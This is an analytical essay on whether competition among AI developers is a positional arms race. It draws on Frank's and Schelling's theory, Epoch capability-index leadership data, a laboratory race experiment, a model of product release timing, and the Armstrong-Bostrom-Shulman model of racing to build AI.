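# The AI race as a positional arms race, and how far arms control explains it

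## What a positional arms race is and how agreements can end one

A positional arms race is a contest in which rivals keep investing more because the rewards go to whoever is ahead, but their investments largely cancel each other out. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, defined the term in *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (2012), a book chapter first published in 1998. His examples included advertising wars, steroid use, cram courses for college entrance tests and cosmetic surgery. Commentators now use the same terms to describe the competition among companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems. Whether the description fits depends on the details of Frank's theory, which he developed for houses, suits and school places.

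The theory starts from a distinction between positional and nonpositional goods, terms that Fred Hirsch coined in 1976. The value of a positional good to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have, while the value of a nonpositional good depends mostly on the good itself. Frank illustrated the difference with two imaginary choices in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*. Most people say they would choose a house of 3,000 square feet where everyone else has 2,000 over one of 4,000 square feet where everyone else has 6,000. But most say they would choose four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. The difference is one of degree, because people also care somewhat about how their holidays compare with others' and how big their houses are in absolute terms.

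A positional externality is the loss one party suffers when a rival's improvement lowers its relative standing. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank, 2008) gives the example of job candidates. If some start wearing expensive tailored suits, the rest make a weaker impression on interviewers, though their own suits haven't changed. Their best response may be to buy expensive suits too. Once everyone has done so, each candidate has the same chance of getting the job as before, but has also paid for an expensive suit.

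### Hockey helmets

Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, found the same pattern in ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report on Teddy Green, a Boston player who had suffered a severe head injury from an opponent's stick. One player told the magazine that it was foolish to skate without a helmet, that he did so because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey said that seeing the injury had convinced him to wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone thought, but Schelling noted that viewers in Boston knew he did not.

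A 2005 Taipei Times column on Schelling's prize explains why hockey players who are free to choose go without helmets. A bareheaded player sees and hears a little better, or intimidates opponents more, which raises his team's odds of winning but also his own risk of injury. If the better odds matter more to him than the added risk, he takes off his helmet. When the other team does the same, the odds of winning return to what they were, and every player is at greater risk. This is why players who never chose to wear a helmet would almost always vote, by secret ballot, for a rule requiring one. According to EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, team owners feared that players in helmets would look alike and be harder to market, and the National Hockey League required helmets only from the 1979–80 season, for new players. The last bareheaded player retired after the 1996–97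 season.

The players quoted in *Newsweek* had other motives for going without helmets besides the competitive edge. Bobby Hull, the Chicago star, cited vanity, and some players feared ridicule. A player who fears only ridicule will happily wear a helmet once the others do, but a player who wants the edge still has as much reason to take his off. A credible promise from the other players to wear helmets would therefore solve the first problem but not the second, while a rule would solve both.

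### The contest in numbers

Suppose that a prize worth 100 goes to one of several rivals, that each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everything the rivals spend, and that nobody gets any money back. With two rivals, one that spends *x* against an opponent's *y* can expect to keep

100 · *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and one spends *x* while the other spends *y*. The first gains from spending one more unit as long as this raises its expected prize by more than one unit, which is true when 100 · *y* / (*x* + *y*)² is greater than 1. If both rivals follow this reasoning, they stop at 25 each. Each then has an even chance of winning, worth 50, and keeps 25 after costs. If each spent only 5, the chances would still be even and each would keep 45. A cap of 5 therefore saves each rival 20 without changing its chance of winning.

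Five rivals fare worse because, by the same reasoning, each spends 16, and together they spend 80, or four fifths of the prize, trying to win it. Each has a one in five chance of winning, which is worth 20, so after subtracting the 16 spent, each gains only 4 on average.

Neither rival can get the saving by cutting its spending alone. The table shows what each can expect to keep, rounded to whole numbers, if each can spend either 5 or 25. A's figure comes first in each cell.

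| | B spends 5 | B spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 5** | 45, 45 | 12, 58 |
| **A spends 25** | 58, 12 | 25, 25 |

If B spends 5, A gets 58 by spending 25 but only 45 by spending 5. If B spends 25, A gets 25 by spending 25 but only 12 by spending 5. The same holds for B, so both spend 25 and get 25 each, although both would prefer the 45 they would get if each spent 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint. Promising to spend 5 doesn't solve the problem, because the more firmly A believes B will keep the promise, the more surely A can count on getting 58 by spending 25.

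With more than two players, a partial agreement may be worth having. Schelling looked for the smallest group whose members gain by restraint even if everyone outside the group carries on, and called its size *k*. In the contest of five, suppose that three rivals agree to spend 5 each while the other two stay at 16. The three now keep about 5.6 each, up from 4. The two outsiders keep 18 each, which the three will resent. An agreement between only two rivals would leave each with 3.6, less than the 4 they had without it, so *k* is three if the outsiders keep spending 16. But the outsiders would now gain by raising their spending to about 23.5 each, which would reduce the three members to about 3 each, and the agreement would then need a fourth member to leave its members better off. Schelling used whaling as an example. If enough vessels hunt without limit, the vessels that respect a quota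 will be no better off for doing so, however many of them there are.

### Why some second good has to lose

Frank argued that competition for rank causes waste only when rank matters more in some domains than in others. People who compete for rank in housing work more hours and give up leisure, where rank matters less. They end up with too much house and too little time off. If rank mattered equally in both, a family would lose as much by moving down in leisure as it gained by moving up in housing, so it would have no reason to shift resources from one to the other.

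Frank thought this had the same structure as a military arms race. Two hostile nations divide their resources between weapons and domestic consumption. Consuming less than its rival would make a nation uncomfortable, but it could lose its independence if it were less well armed. Each nation therefore shifts resources from consumption to weapons and the other matches it, so both consume less and neither is more secure than before.

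So for any supposed positional arms race, one has to ask what is losing resources. Safety is a likely candidate. In *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply*, an exchange with the economist David Friedman, Frank (2010) called health and safety among the least positional of all demands. The hockey player who plays without a helmet trades safety for rank, and so does the worker who takes a riskier job for higher pay to afford a house near a better school. In the parallel for AI companies, capability would be the positional good and safety work would lose resources, though Frank was writing about what people want for themselves, not how firms set budgets.

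People's answers to questions about imaginary houses are weak evidence of what they would do with real ones, but surveys at least compare goods systematically. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, cites four articles with data. Its writer found them after complaining that Frank's book *Luxury Fever* offered no evidence that the activities Frank wanted to tax were more positional than those he wanted to encourage. In one of the articles, from 2007, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson reported that a random sample of people in Sweden treated income and cars as highly positional, in contrast to leisure and car safety. Frank's argument needs this pattern, and the survey supports it at least for those goods in that country.

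### Norms, rules and taxes

A positional arms control agreement, in Frank's terminology, is a rule or norm that limits such investments for all rivals at once. His informal examples include norms in favor of modest consumption, tacit understandings among news organizations not to dwell on lurid stories, and students' ostracism of "nerds", whose extra study raises the standard for everybody. Such norms need little administration, but he noted that economic forces had broken down many of them in recent years. Formal examples include random drug tests for athletes and age requirements for kindergarten, which stop parents from holding a child back a year to give it a head start on its classmates. American overtime law makes employers pay a premium for work beyond 40 hours a week, which slows a contest for promotion in which everyone stays late and nobody gets ahead.

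Frank's preferred remedy was a tax. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004), a lecture at the University of Tasmania, models it on the charge that governments levy on polluters. A charge leaves each firm free to decide how far to cut back, so the firms that can cut most cheaply do most of the cutting. In the same spirit, he proposed higher income tax rates for top earners and, in the 2008 article, a progressive consumption tax. In the contest between two rivals, a tax of 4 on every unit spent brings each rival's spending down from 25 to 5, just as the cap does. But each also pays 20 in tax, and so keeps 25, as before. The 40 that used to be wasted becomes public revenue, whereas under a cap the rivals keep it, so one would expect them to lobby for the cap.

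No contestant can do any of this alone without falling behind. The candidate who goes back to a cheap suit loses out at the interview, and the family that refuses to bid up the price of a house sends its children to a worse school. In the numerical contest, if one rival cuts its spending from 25 to 5 while the other stays at 25, its chance of winning falls from one in two to one in six. Frank also thought it was often impractical for the parties to negotiate a private solution, so he turned to the state.

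Frank did not think a positional externality was enough by itself to justify state intervention. In the lecture, he drew on John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and he treated such harm as necessary but not sufficient. He imagined that people who like purple shirts would pay $1,000 to wear them, while people who hate the sight would pay $2,000 to be rid of it. A ban looks efficient, but the freedom to choose one's clothes has a value beyond any single shirt, and the people offended may get used to purple. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Frank wanted to compare, in practical terms, the harm an action does with the harm that restricting it would do.

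### The dispute over Frank's case

In *Assume the Positional*, Kashdan and Klein (2006) accepted that positional goods are scarce in the way Frank described, but denied that this justified his taxes. They argued that his case rests on several shaky assumptions: that comparisons of happiness over time are useful, that winner-take-all markets are widespread, that voluntary arrangements fail to deal with the externality, and that leisure and government activity are much less positional than the things he would tax. They added that Frank had not addressed the usual reasons to distrust the expansion of government, and that whoever proposes coercion bears the burden of proof.

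Frank replied in the same journal. *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously* (Frank, 2006) first addresses the two critics' charge that he was short of "libertarian sensibilities". His other writings of those years address the substance of their criticism. A frequent objection to his theory is that it dignifies envy. He answered that many important rewards depend on relative spending, whatever people feel about it. In the 2004 lecture, he supported this with data from 181 American school districts. The median house cost about $38,000 more where the ratio of a 95th-percentile family's earnings to the median family's was one point higher, after allowing for median income, the share of retired people and school spending. This is a correlation with few controls, and unequal districts may have expensive houses for other reasons. Still, a family that cannot afford a house in a good school district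 loses access to its schools, whether or not it envies richer families.

The Swedish survey supports Frank on leisure, but his critics have the stronger case on voluntary arrangements, partly because of evidence he supplied himself. He observed that pay within firms varies less than productivity does, and explained that firms pay their less productive workers extra for accepting low rank among their colleagues. If so, the labor market already deals with part of the externality. *Frank Folds*, another post on Overcoming Bias, extends the point to clubs and homeowners' associations and concludes that little is left for the state to correct. Firms, clubs and associations can reduce the externality because they choose their members and set the terms. Competing companies or states often belong to no common body that could do the same for them.

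Spending on a contest can also benefit people outside it. Henderson, in *Some Status Games Are Worth Playing*, recalls a paper in which the economist Roger Congleton distinguishes wasteful status contests from those that are not. In the contest of two rivals, money bought nothing except a better chance at the prize. Suppose instead that every unit spent brought outsiders half a unit of benefit. The cap would still save the two rivals 40, but everyone else would lose 20 in benefits. Spending by AI companies yields products that people use as well as a place in the ranking, so any estimate of what a cap would save should also count what users would lose.

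### Positional loss and shared hazard

In all the cases so far, a rival's investment does harm by changing who is ahead. An AI race may also contain a shared hazard, meaning a risk of catastrophe that one developer's work imposes on everyone, including every developer. The two harms are easy to confuse because both fall on people who did not choose them. Heavy cars also endanger others. In his 2004 lecture, Frank noted that the odds of dying in a collision rise about fivefold when the other vehicle is one of the largest sport utility vehicles. But the driver of the heavy car is better protected than the people it endangers, which is a reason to buy a bigger one. A shared hazard offers no such protection to the developer that creates it, even if that developer comes first.

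Equal restraint is enough to end a positional loss, because only the ranking matters and equal restraint doesn't change it. It may not be enough against a shared hazard, which depends on the total amount of dangerous work or on what the least careful party does. Outsiders gain from any reduction in a danger that threatens them too, but they may lose from a cap on a positional contest if the spending benefited them.

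A shared hazard can even change which game the rivals are playing. Suppose that in the same contest, once either rival spends 25, both face an expected loss of 20 each, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 200. The danger is no greater if both spend 25.

| | B spends 5 | B spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 5** | 45, 45 | −8, 38 |
| **A spends 25** | 38, −8 | 5, 5 |

A no longer gains by cheating a restrained rival, since it would get 38 instead of 45. But if the rival spends 25, restraint leaves A at −8, while joining in leaves it with 5. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. With these numbers, each must put the chance of that above about two in three. If instead each big spender added a separate danger that reduced both sides' payoffs by the same amount, the game would remain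 a prisoner's dilemma for reductions below about 13. For larger reductions, each side would hold back whatever the other did.

Schelling's paper gives an everyday example with the same structure. Everyone needs 100 watts to read by and owns a 60-watt bulb, and a neighbor's bulb gives half as much light as one's own. A person with both neighbors' lights on has 120 watts and can read, but with only one of them on has 90 and can't. If the people are in a circle, all will keep their lights on as long as all the others do, but nobody will bother if the neighbors' lights are off. In a line, the two at the ends can never read, because each has only one neighbor. They switch off their lights, which leaves the next two with too little light to read, and so on to the middle.

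The two games call for different agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party gains by breaking the agreement even when it is certain the other will keep it, so the agreement needs penalties. In an assurance game, each party wants to keep to the terms if it can see the other doing so, so good information may be enough. States in an arms race do not always know which game they are in. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war, compares unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation under different patterns of preference. It lists imperfect intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation among the complications.

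### What arms control meant to Schelling and Halperin

Schelling also helped found arms control theory. He and Morton Halperin defined arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), and Michael Krepon, who reproduces the definition in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), considers it the most widely used. It starts from the recognition that a country's military relation with its potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". The two sides also share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes. The definition therefore covers both Frank's positional waste, which is the cost of the competition, and a shared hazard, which is the unwanted war. On the shared hazard, the political scientist Robert Jervis noted that perhaps only one side can win a war,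 but both can lose it. The assurance game applies here too, since two states that both prefer peace might still fight because each fears a surprise attack and thinks it safer to strike first, as Jervis described in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*.

Rivals can do this without becoming friends or even disarming. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, wanted each side's retaliatory forces to be more secure and less prone to accidents. He thought a government could work with its enemies on this as part of its own military policy, while still competing with them over everything else. Jervis thought the idea was more limited against a highly aggressive state. Some cooperation may still be possible, since nobody wants an accidental nuclear war, but in many areas good military policy will no longer be good arms control.

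## Competition among AI companies since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success set off competition among large technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and younger firms, such as Anthropic and xAI. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, calls this a "barely controlled" race among about five companies in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, though he says there could be as few as two or as many as a dozen. The competition is positional in Frank's sense only if the rewards depend on rank, the rivals' investments largely cancel out, and something less positional, such as safety testing, loses resources.

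### How long a lead lasts

The research organization Epoch AI combines each language model's results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, ranked first on the index for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

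These figures count models, so a new leader can come from the same company as the previous one. The table lists the successive leaders from August 2025 to June 2026 among the publicly available models that Epoch scored.

| Model | Company | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 7, 2025 | 150.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 18, 2025 | 153.43 |
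| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 154.72 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 155.85 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 157.91 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | 161.29 |

The leading model changed six times, but the leading company changed only twice, and OpenAI was behind for just 23 days. Its rivals were close, though. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.00, and Epoch's margins of error for it and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely. The order can also depend on the index used. In September 2026, a different index, published by Artificial Analysis (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second.

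Artificial Analysis also keeps some of its test material secret to make it harder for the labs to game the results. A company that tunes its model to known test questions rises in the ranking without making the model more useful, and if its rivals do the same, nobody gains. This would be a purely positional investment, though the precaution doesn't show how often such tuning happens.

Companies may want to lead for reasons other than prestige. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) give several reasons why being early should be an advantage. People who use a model generate data that helps to improve it, which attracts more users. A lab with a better model can use it to write code for the next one, and Google reported in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code. Customers who build their work around one company's system also find it hard to switch.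 But the paper also cites Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak where rivals can get the same data or where more of it soon stops helping.

If having a lead in capability made it much easier to stay ahead, leads would probably last longer than seven weeks. But a company that loses first place on an index can still keep the customers it won while it was there, especially if they find it hard to leave. Epoch's index doesn't measure sales, so it shows that the contest for rank is close but not how much companies gain from ranking higher.

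### What the investment buys

Ferguson assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will together spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion on capital projects over five years. To earn a 10 percent return on the higher figure, they would need $900 billion a year in profit after energy costs and depreciation. He estimates that this would require $2.7 trillion in annual revenue, which he considers ambitious, and warns of a possible recession if the investment fails.

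These figures are assumptions about the future. Even if they prove right, they wouldn't show that the spending was positional, because a single company with no rivals could also build too many data centers. Spending is wasteful in Frank's sense when rivals match each other's spending and end up ranked in the same order as before.

Some of the spending does look like a positional arms race. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power, or compute, used to train the most powerful models grew tenfold every year for a decade. A lab had to keep up with that growth just to hold its place. More compute doesn't reliably lead to a higher rank. Epoch estimates, speculatively, that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, between seven and eight times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 scored 147.10 when it came out in July 2025, and GPT-5 beat that score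 a month later.

The top score still rose by more than 11 points in under nine months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, while the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 was 0.29 points. Rank is positional because only one company can be first, but users benefit from a better model whichever company made it. In Frank's housing example, by contrast, everybody could build a larger house and most people would feel no better off.

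A given level of capability has also become cheaper to produce. Epoch gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, almost the same score as GPT-5 and estimates that it took about a seventh of the training compute. These estimates are uncertain and exclude the cost of running the model, but other models fit the same trend. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, scored slightly higher in March 2026 than Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025. Smaller models generally cost less to run, so companies can charge less for them. Kimi K2.6, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed GPT-5's score within nine months of GPT-5's release.

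Use of AI is also growing. Ferguson reports that in May 2025 more than 20,000 people in the American armed forces used Maven, a data system that works alongside Anthropic's Claude, and that the number may since have approached 50,000. Military use can be positional between states, but other uses, such as writing software, can benefit people without making anyone else worse off. When demand grows, several companies can gain revenue at once. The prize in the commercial race is therefore not fixed, unlike the prize of 100 in the numerical contest.

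### Whether safety work loses out

Companies do much of their safety testing in private, so it is harder to find out whether they skimp on it than to see who leads an index. The *International AI Safety Report*, as Choi and colleagues summarize it, warns that the drive to outpace competitors can lead companies to spend less time and money on risks. To show that a company gave in to this incentive, one would need to know how long its tests were meant to take, how long they took, and why the plan changed.

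Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". His statement is notable because Anthropic has a reputation for caution and its founders left OpenAI partly over how it handled safety. Choi and colleagues take the statement as evidence of pressure to make safety a lower priority, but the passage they quote doesn't mention a rival, a release date or a test that the company cut short.

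The release dates in Epoch's table also suggest that companies may time their releases against each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 0.3 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead. But the timing could also be chance, given how many models the companies release. Alibaba and Moonshot, for instance, also released models on the same day in April 2026. Even if a company does bring a launch forward to compete, it can do so as easily by skipping a marketing campaign as by skipping a safety test.

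At least one company has held back a powerful model that it could have released to everyone. Anthropic's Mythos found security flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic gave access to more than 50 large organizations, along with $100 million in credits, under a program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI then offered GPT-5.5 first to "critical cyber defenders". Ferguson thinks Glasswing was a threat to Anthropic's rivals, since it showed major customers how powerful the model was. Even if he is right, Anthropic gave up sales it could have made by releasing Mythos more widely, so competition for reputation may sometimes reward caution.

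American federal policy does little to stop a company that wants to test less. Ferguson reports that under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the government asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release, but that taking part is voluntary. A company that does so while its rivals don't could lose a month, which is more than half the median stay at the top of Epoch's index.

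### A race in the laboratory

Since companies rarely reveal how they make such decisions, researchers have put ordinary people in a similar position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, each company chose between safe development, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

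Whoever had taken more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the safe player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player 2.4. A winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk that losers did not face. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

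How much a player should fear the setback depends on the other player's choices. The table shows a player's expected earnings over a race of average length, nine rounds, if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

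At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a player earns more by playing unsafe, whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is an assurance game, in which a player does best by matching the other and both do far better if both are safe. A prisoner's dilemma would arise at a maximum risk between about 13 and 52 percent, which none of the groups faced. Real players could change course from round to round, so the actual game was more complicated than the table.

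After the first round, participants chose unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. They chose unsafe that often at 90 percent even though two players who always did so could expect to earn about 7 units each instead of 59. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would play safer at 90 percent than at 60, which did not happen. Their other main prediction, that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, also failed.

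The clearest other pattern they found was that participants tended to respond in kind. Their odds of choosing unsafe were about twice as high when the opponent had done so in the previous round. Those who had lagged behind also tended to choose unsafe more often, which gave the paper its title, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes mainly from rounds that followed a safe choice by both players, where each extra step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was just statistically significant at the usual threshold when the researchers allowed for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not when they didn't (p = 0.113).

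Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the pattern was absent or slightly reversed. A simpler analysis, which assumes that position affects all players in the same way, suggests that players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, but this result was also not significant. The experiment therefore offers good evidence that people copied their opponent's risky behavior, but only tentative evidence that falling behind led them to take more risks.

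Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which simulated players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe or unsafe and then copy their opponent's last move. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when copying is close to random. With the best-fitting settings, a player who sees another earn 10 units more adopts the other's strategy only 52 or 53 percent of the time. The fit therefore only weakly supports the idea that success spreads unsafe strategies.

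A laboratory game like this can show that people will take serious risks in a race even when they have no stake in AI and both players would do better by playing safe. It can't show how much of this risk-taking comes from competition, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe choices also earned players 1.4 units more per round whatever the opponent did, so some people might have made them without a rival. A version with a single player and a fixed target would help separate the effect of competition from the effect of the higher payoff.

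Companies differ from these participants in ways that could push the result in either direction. They stand to win or lose far more than £2, face several rivals at once, and have reputations, boards and regulators to consider. A lab that falls behind can hire more researchers or buy more compute instead of dropping its tests. A setback in the game hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an unsafe AI system could also harm the public and the company's competitors.

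### Releasing too early or too late

In a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, Choi and colleagues model a decision companies face in practice, whether to release a product now or keep testing it. Two firms compete over two periods, and neither knows whether its technology is safe. A firm that releases in the first period finds out and can withdraw an unsafe product before the second, but it has to pay for any harm done in the meantime. A firm that waits can run a test that catches some or all unsafe products. If its rival has released, it can also learn from what happened, because the two technologies are similar and probably share flaws. But a rival that already has a safe product on the market keeps more than half the customers.

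Suppose that a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm that has the whole market, while an unsafe one costs that firm 120 in liability. Two firms that share the market also share the profits and liability. Each technology has an even chance of being safe, with a 40 percent chance that both are safe, a 40 percent chance that neither is, and a 20 percent chance that only one is. Suppose also that the test is perfect, so an early release would reveal nothing that the test wouldn't.

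In this case, the firms would earn the most in total if both waited, because an early release loses 10 on average in the first period. But if an early firm keeps 80 percent of the market, a head start is worth 12 on average, because it brings an extra 30 percent of the market in the 40 percent of cases where both products turn out to be safe. A firm that releases alone therefore gains 2 compared with waiting. If its rival will release anyway, releasing too is even more attractive, because the two share the first-period loss and neither gets a head start. The first three rows of the table show how the result changes with the market share an early firm keeps.

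| Example | Both wait | Both release | Release alone | Wait while rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, early firm keeps 80% | 30 | 25 | 32 | 18 |
| Perfect test, early firm keeps 70% | 30 | 25 | 28 | 22 |
| Perfect test, early firm keeps 60% | 30 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| Imperfect test, identical technologies, early firm keeps 60% | 8 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

At 80 percent, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma and both release too early. At 70 percent, they are in an assurance game, so they may both wait or both release early. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by the "fear of missing out". At 60 percent, waiting is better whatever the rival does, even though a firm that releases first still gets the larger share. Competition for customers therefore causes a rush only when the advantage of being first outweighs the expected loss from an early failure.

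The rush can get worse when firms' technologies are more similar, because their products are then more likely to be safe or unsafe together. A firm with a safe product is therefore more likely to face a rival that also has one, and a head start is worth more when there is a competitor. This matters for AI companies because many of their systems rely on similar methods.

The last row of the table shows another prisoner's dilemma, but here the selfish choice is to wait. The two technologies are identical and have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 100, and the test catches about 77 percent of unsafe products. If both firms released early, they would learn for certain whether the technology was safe, and each could expect 10. But a firm that waits and lets its rival find out can expect 16, while the rival can expect only 4. So both wait, and each can expect 8.

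The firms' reluctance to release first lowers their combined profits, but it can benefit the public because the firms don't pay for all the harm an unsafe product does. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to society is large enough, and the two periods matter about equally, the public is better off when neither firm releases early.

The model leaves out some features of the AI race that the evidence on companies suggests are important. Its main version assumes positional competition, because the market has a fixed size and an early firm gains partly by taking customers who would have gone to its rival. Each firm also has only one product to release, while real labs replace their AI models every few months and can win back the lead. Firms in the model don't choose how much to spend on safety, so it can explain why a company would launch before finishing its tests but not why it would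 give its safety team a smaller budget.

Higher liability could discourage premature releases. In the first example, raising it from 120 to more than 148 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. Choi and colleagues also propose weakening the advantage of being first, for instance by supporting models that anyone can download. They would give academic researchers more access to compute and data to make AI systems less alike. But they doubt governments can do much to change these conditions, and think direct rules on risky releases, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, may be needed as well.

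## The first formal model of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) described a race in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. They assumed that this AI would be so powerful that every team would badly want to finish first, even if that meant skimping on safety. The paper began as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Economists and political scientists have since changed the model's assumptions, sometimes with opposite results.

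### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI and is equally likely to be any number between 0 and µ. The team then chooses its level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety, since its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

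A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins. If µ is small, a team that cuts safety can easily overtake a more capable one. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

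### A race between two teams

If two teams race with µ and enmity both equal to 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium. Each then has an even chance of winning, and the winner has an even chance of causing a disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25.

If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.5, so it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its level of safety.

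Both teams would be better off with total safety. Each would still have an even chance of winning, but the AI would always work, so each team's expected payoff would be 0.5. However, a team facing a totally safe rival does best by cutting its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54 and lowers the rival's to 0.33. The rival then has a reason to cut its safety too. Armstrong and colleagues call the result a ratchet, in which each team gives up a little more safety in response to the other.

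The outcome changes if the teams learn about capabilities. The table shows the chance of disaster for two pairs of teams, one closely matched and one not.

| What each team knows | Capabilities 0.8 and 0.5 | Capabilities 0.9 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 60% | 55% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 30% |

In this example, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that number, so the stronger team in the close race chooses 0.4. When both teams know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead, here 0.3. If it chose 0.5 instead, its score would be 0.3, and the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. At full enmity the weaker team would do so, because it gets nothing if it loses, and a 20 percent chance of success is better than that. With a safety of 0.3, the leader scores 0.5, which the weaker team cannot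 beat even by taking no precautions.

When enmity is lower, the leader can choose more safety, up to 0.6 if *e* is 0.5. The weaker team could still win by setting its own safety just below 0.3, but that would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win, since half of 0.6 is also 0.3.

### What makes the race more dangerous

The next table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

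| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

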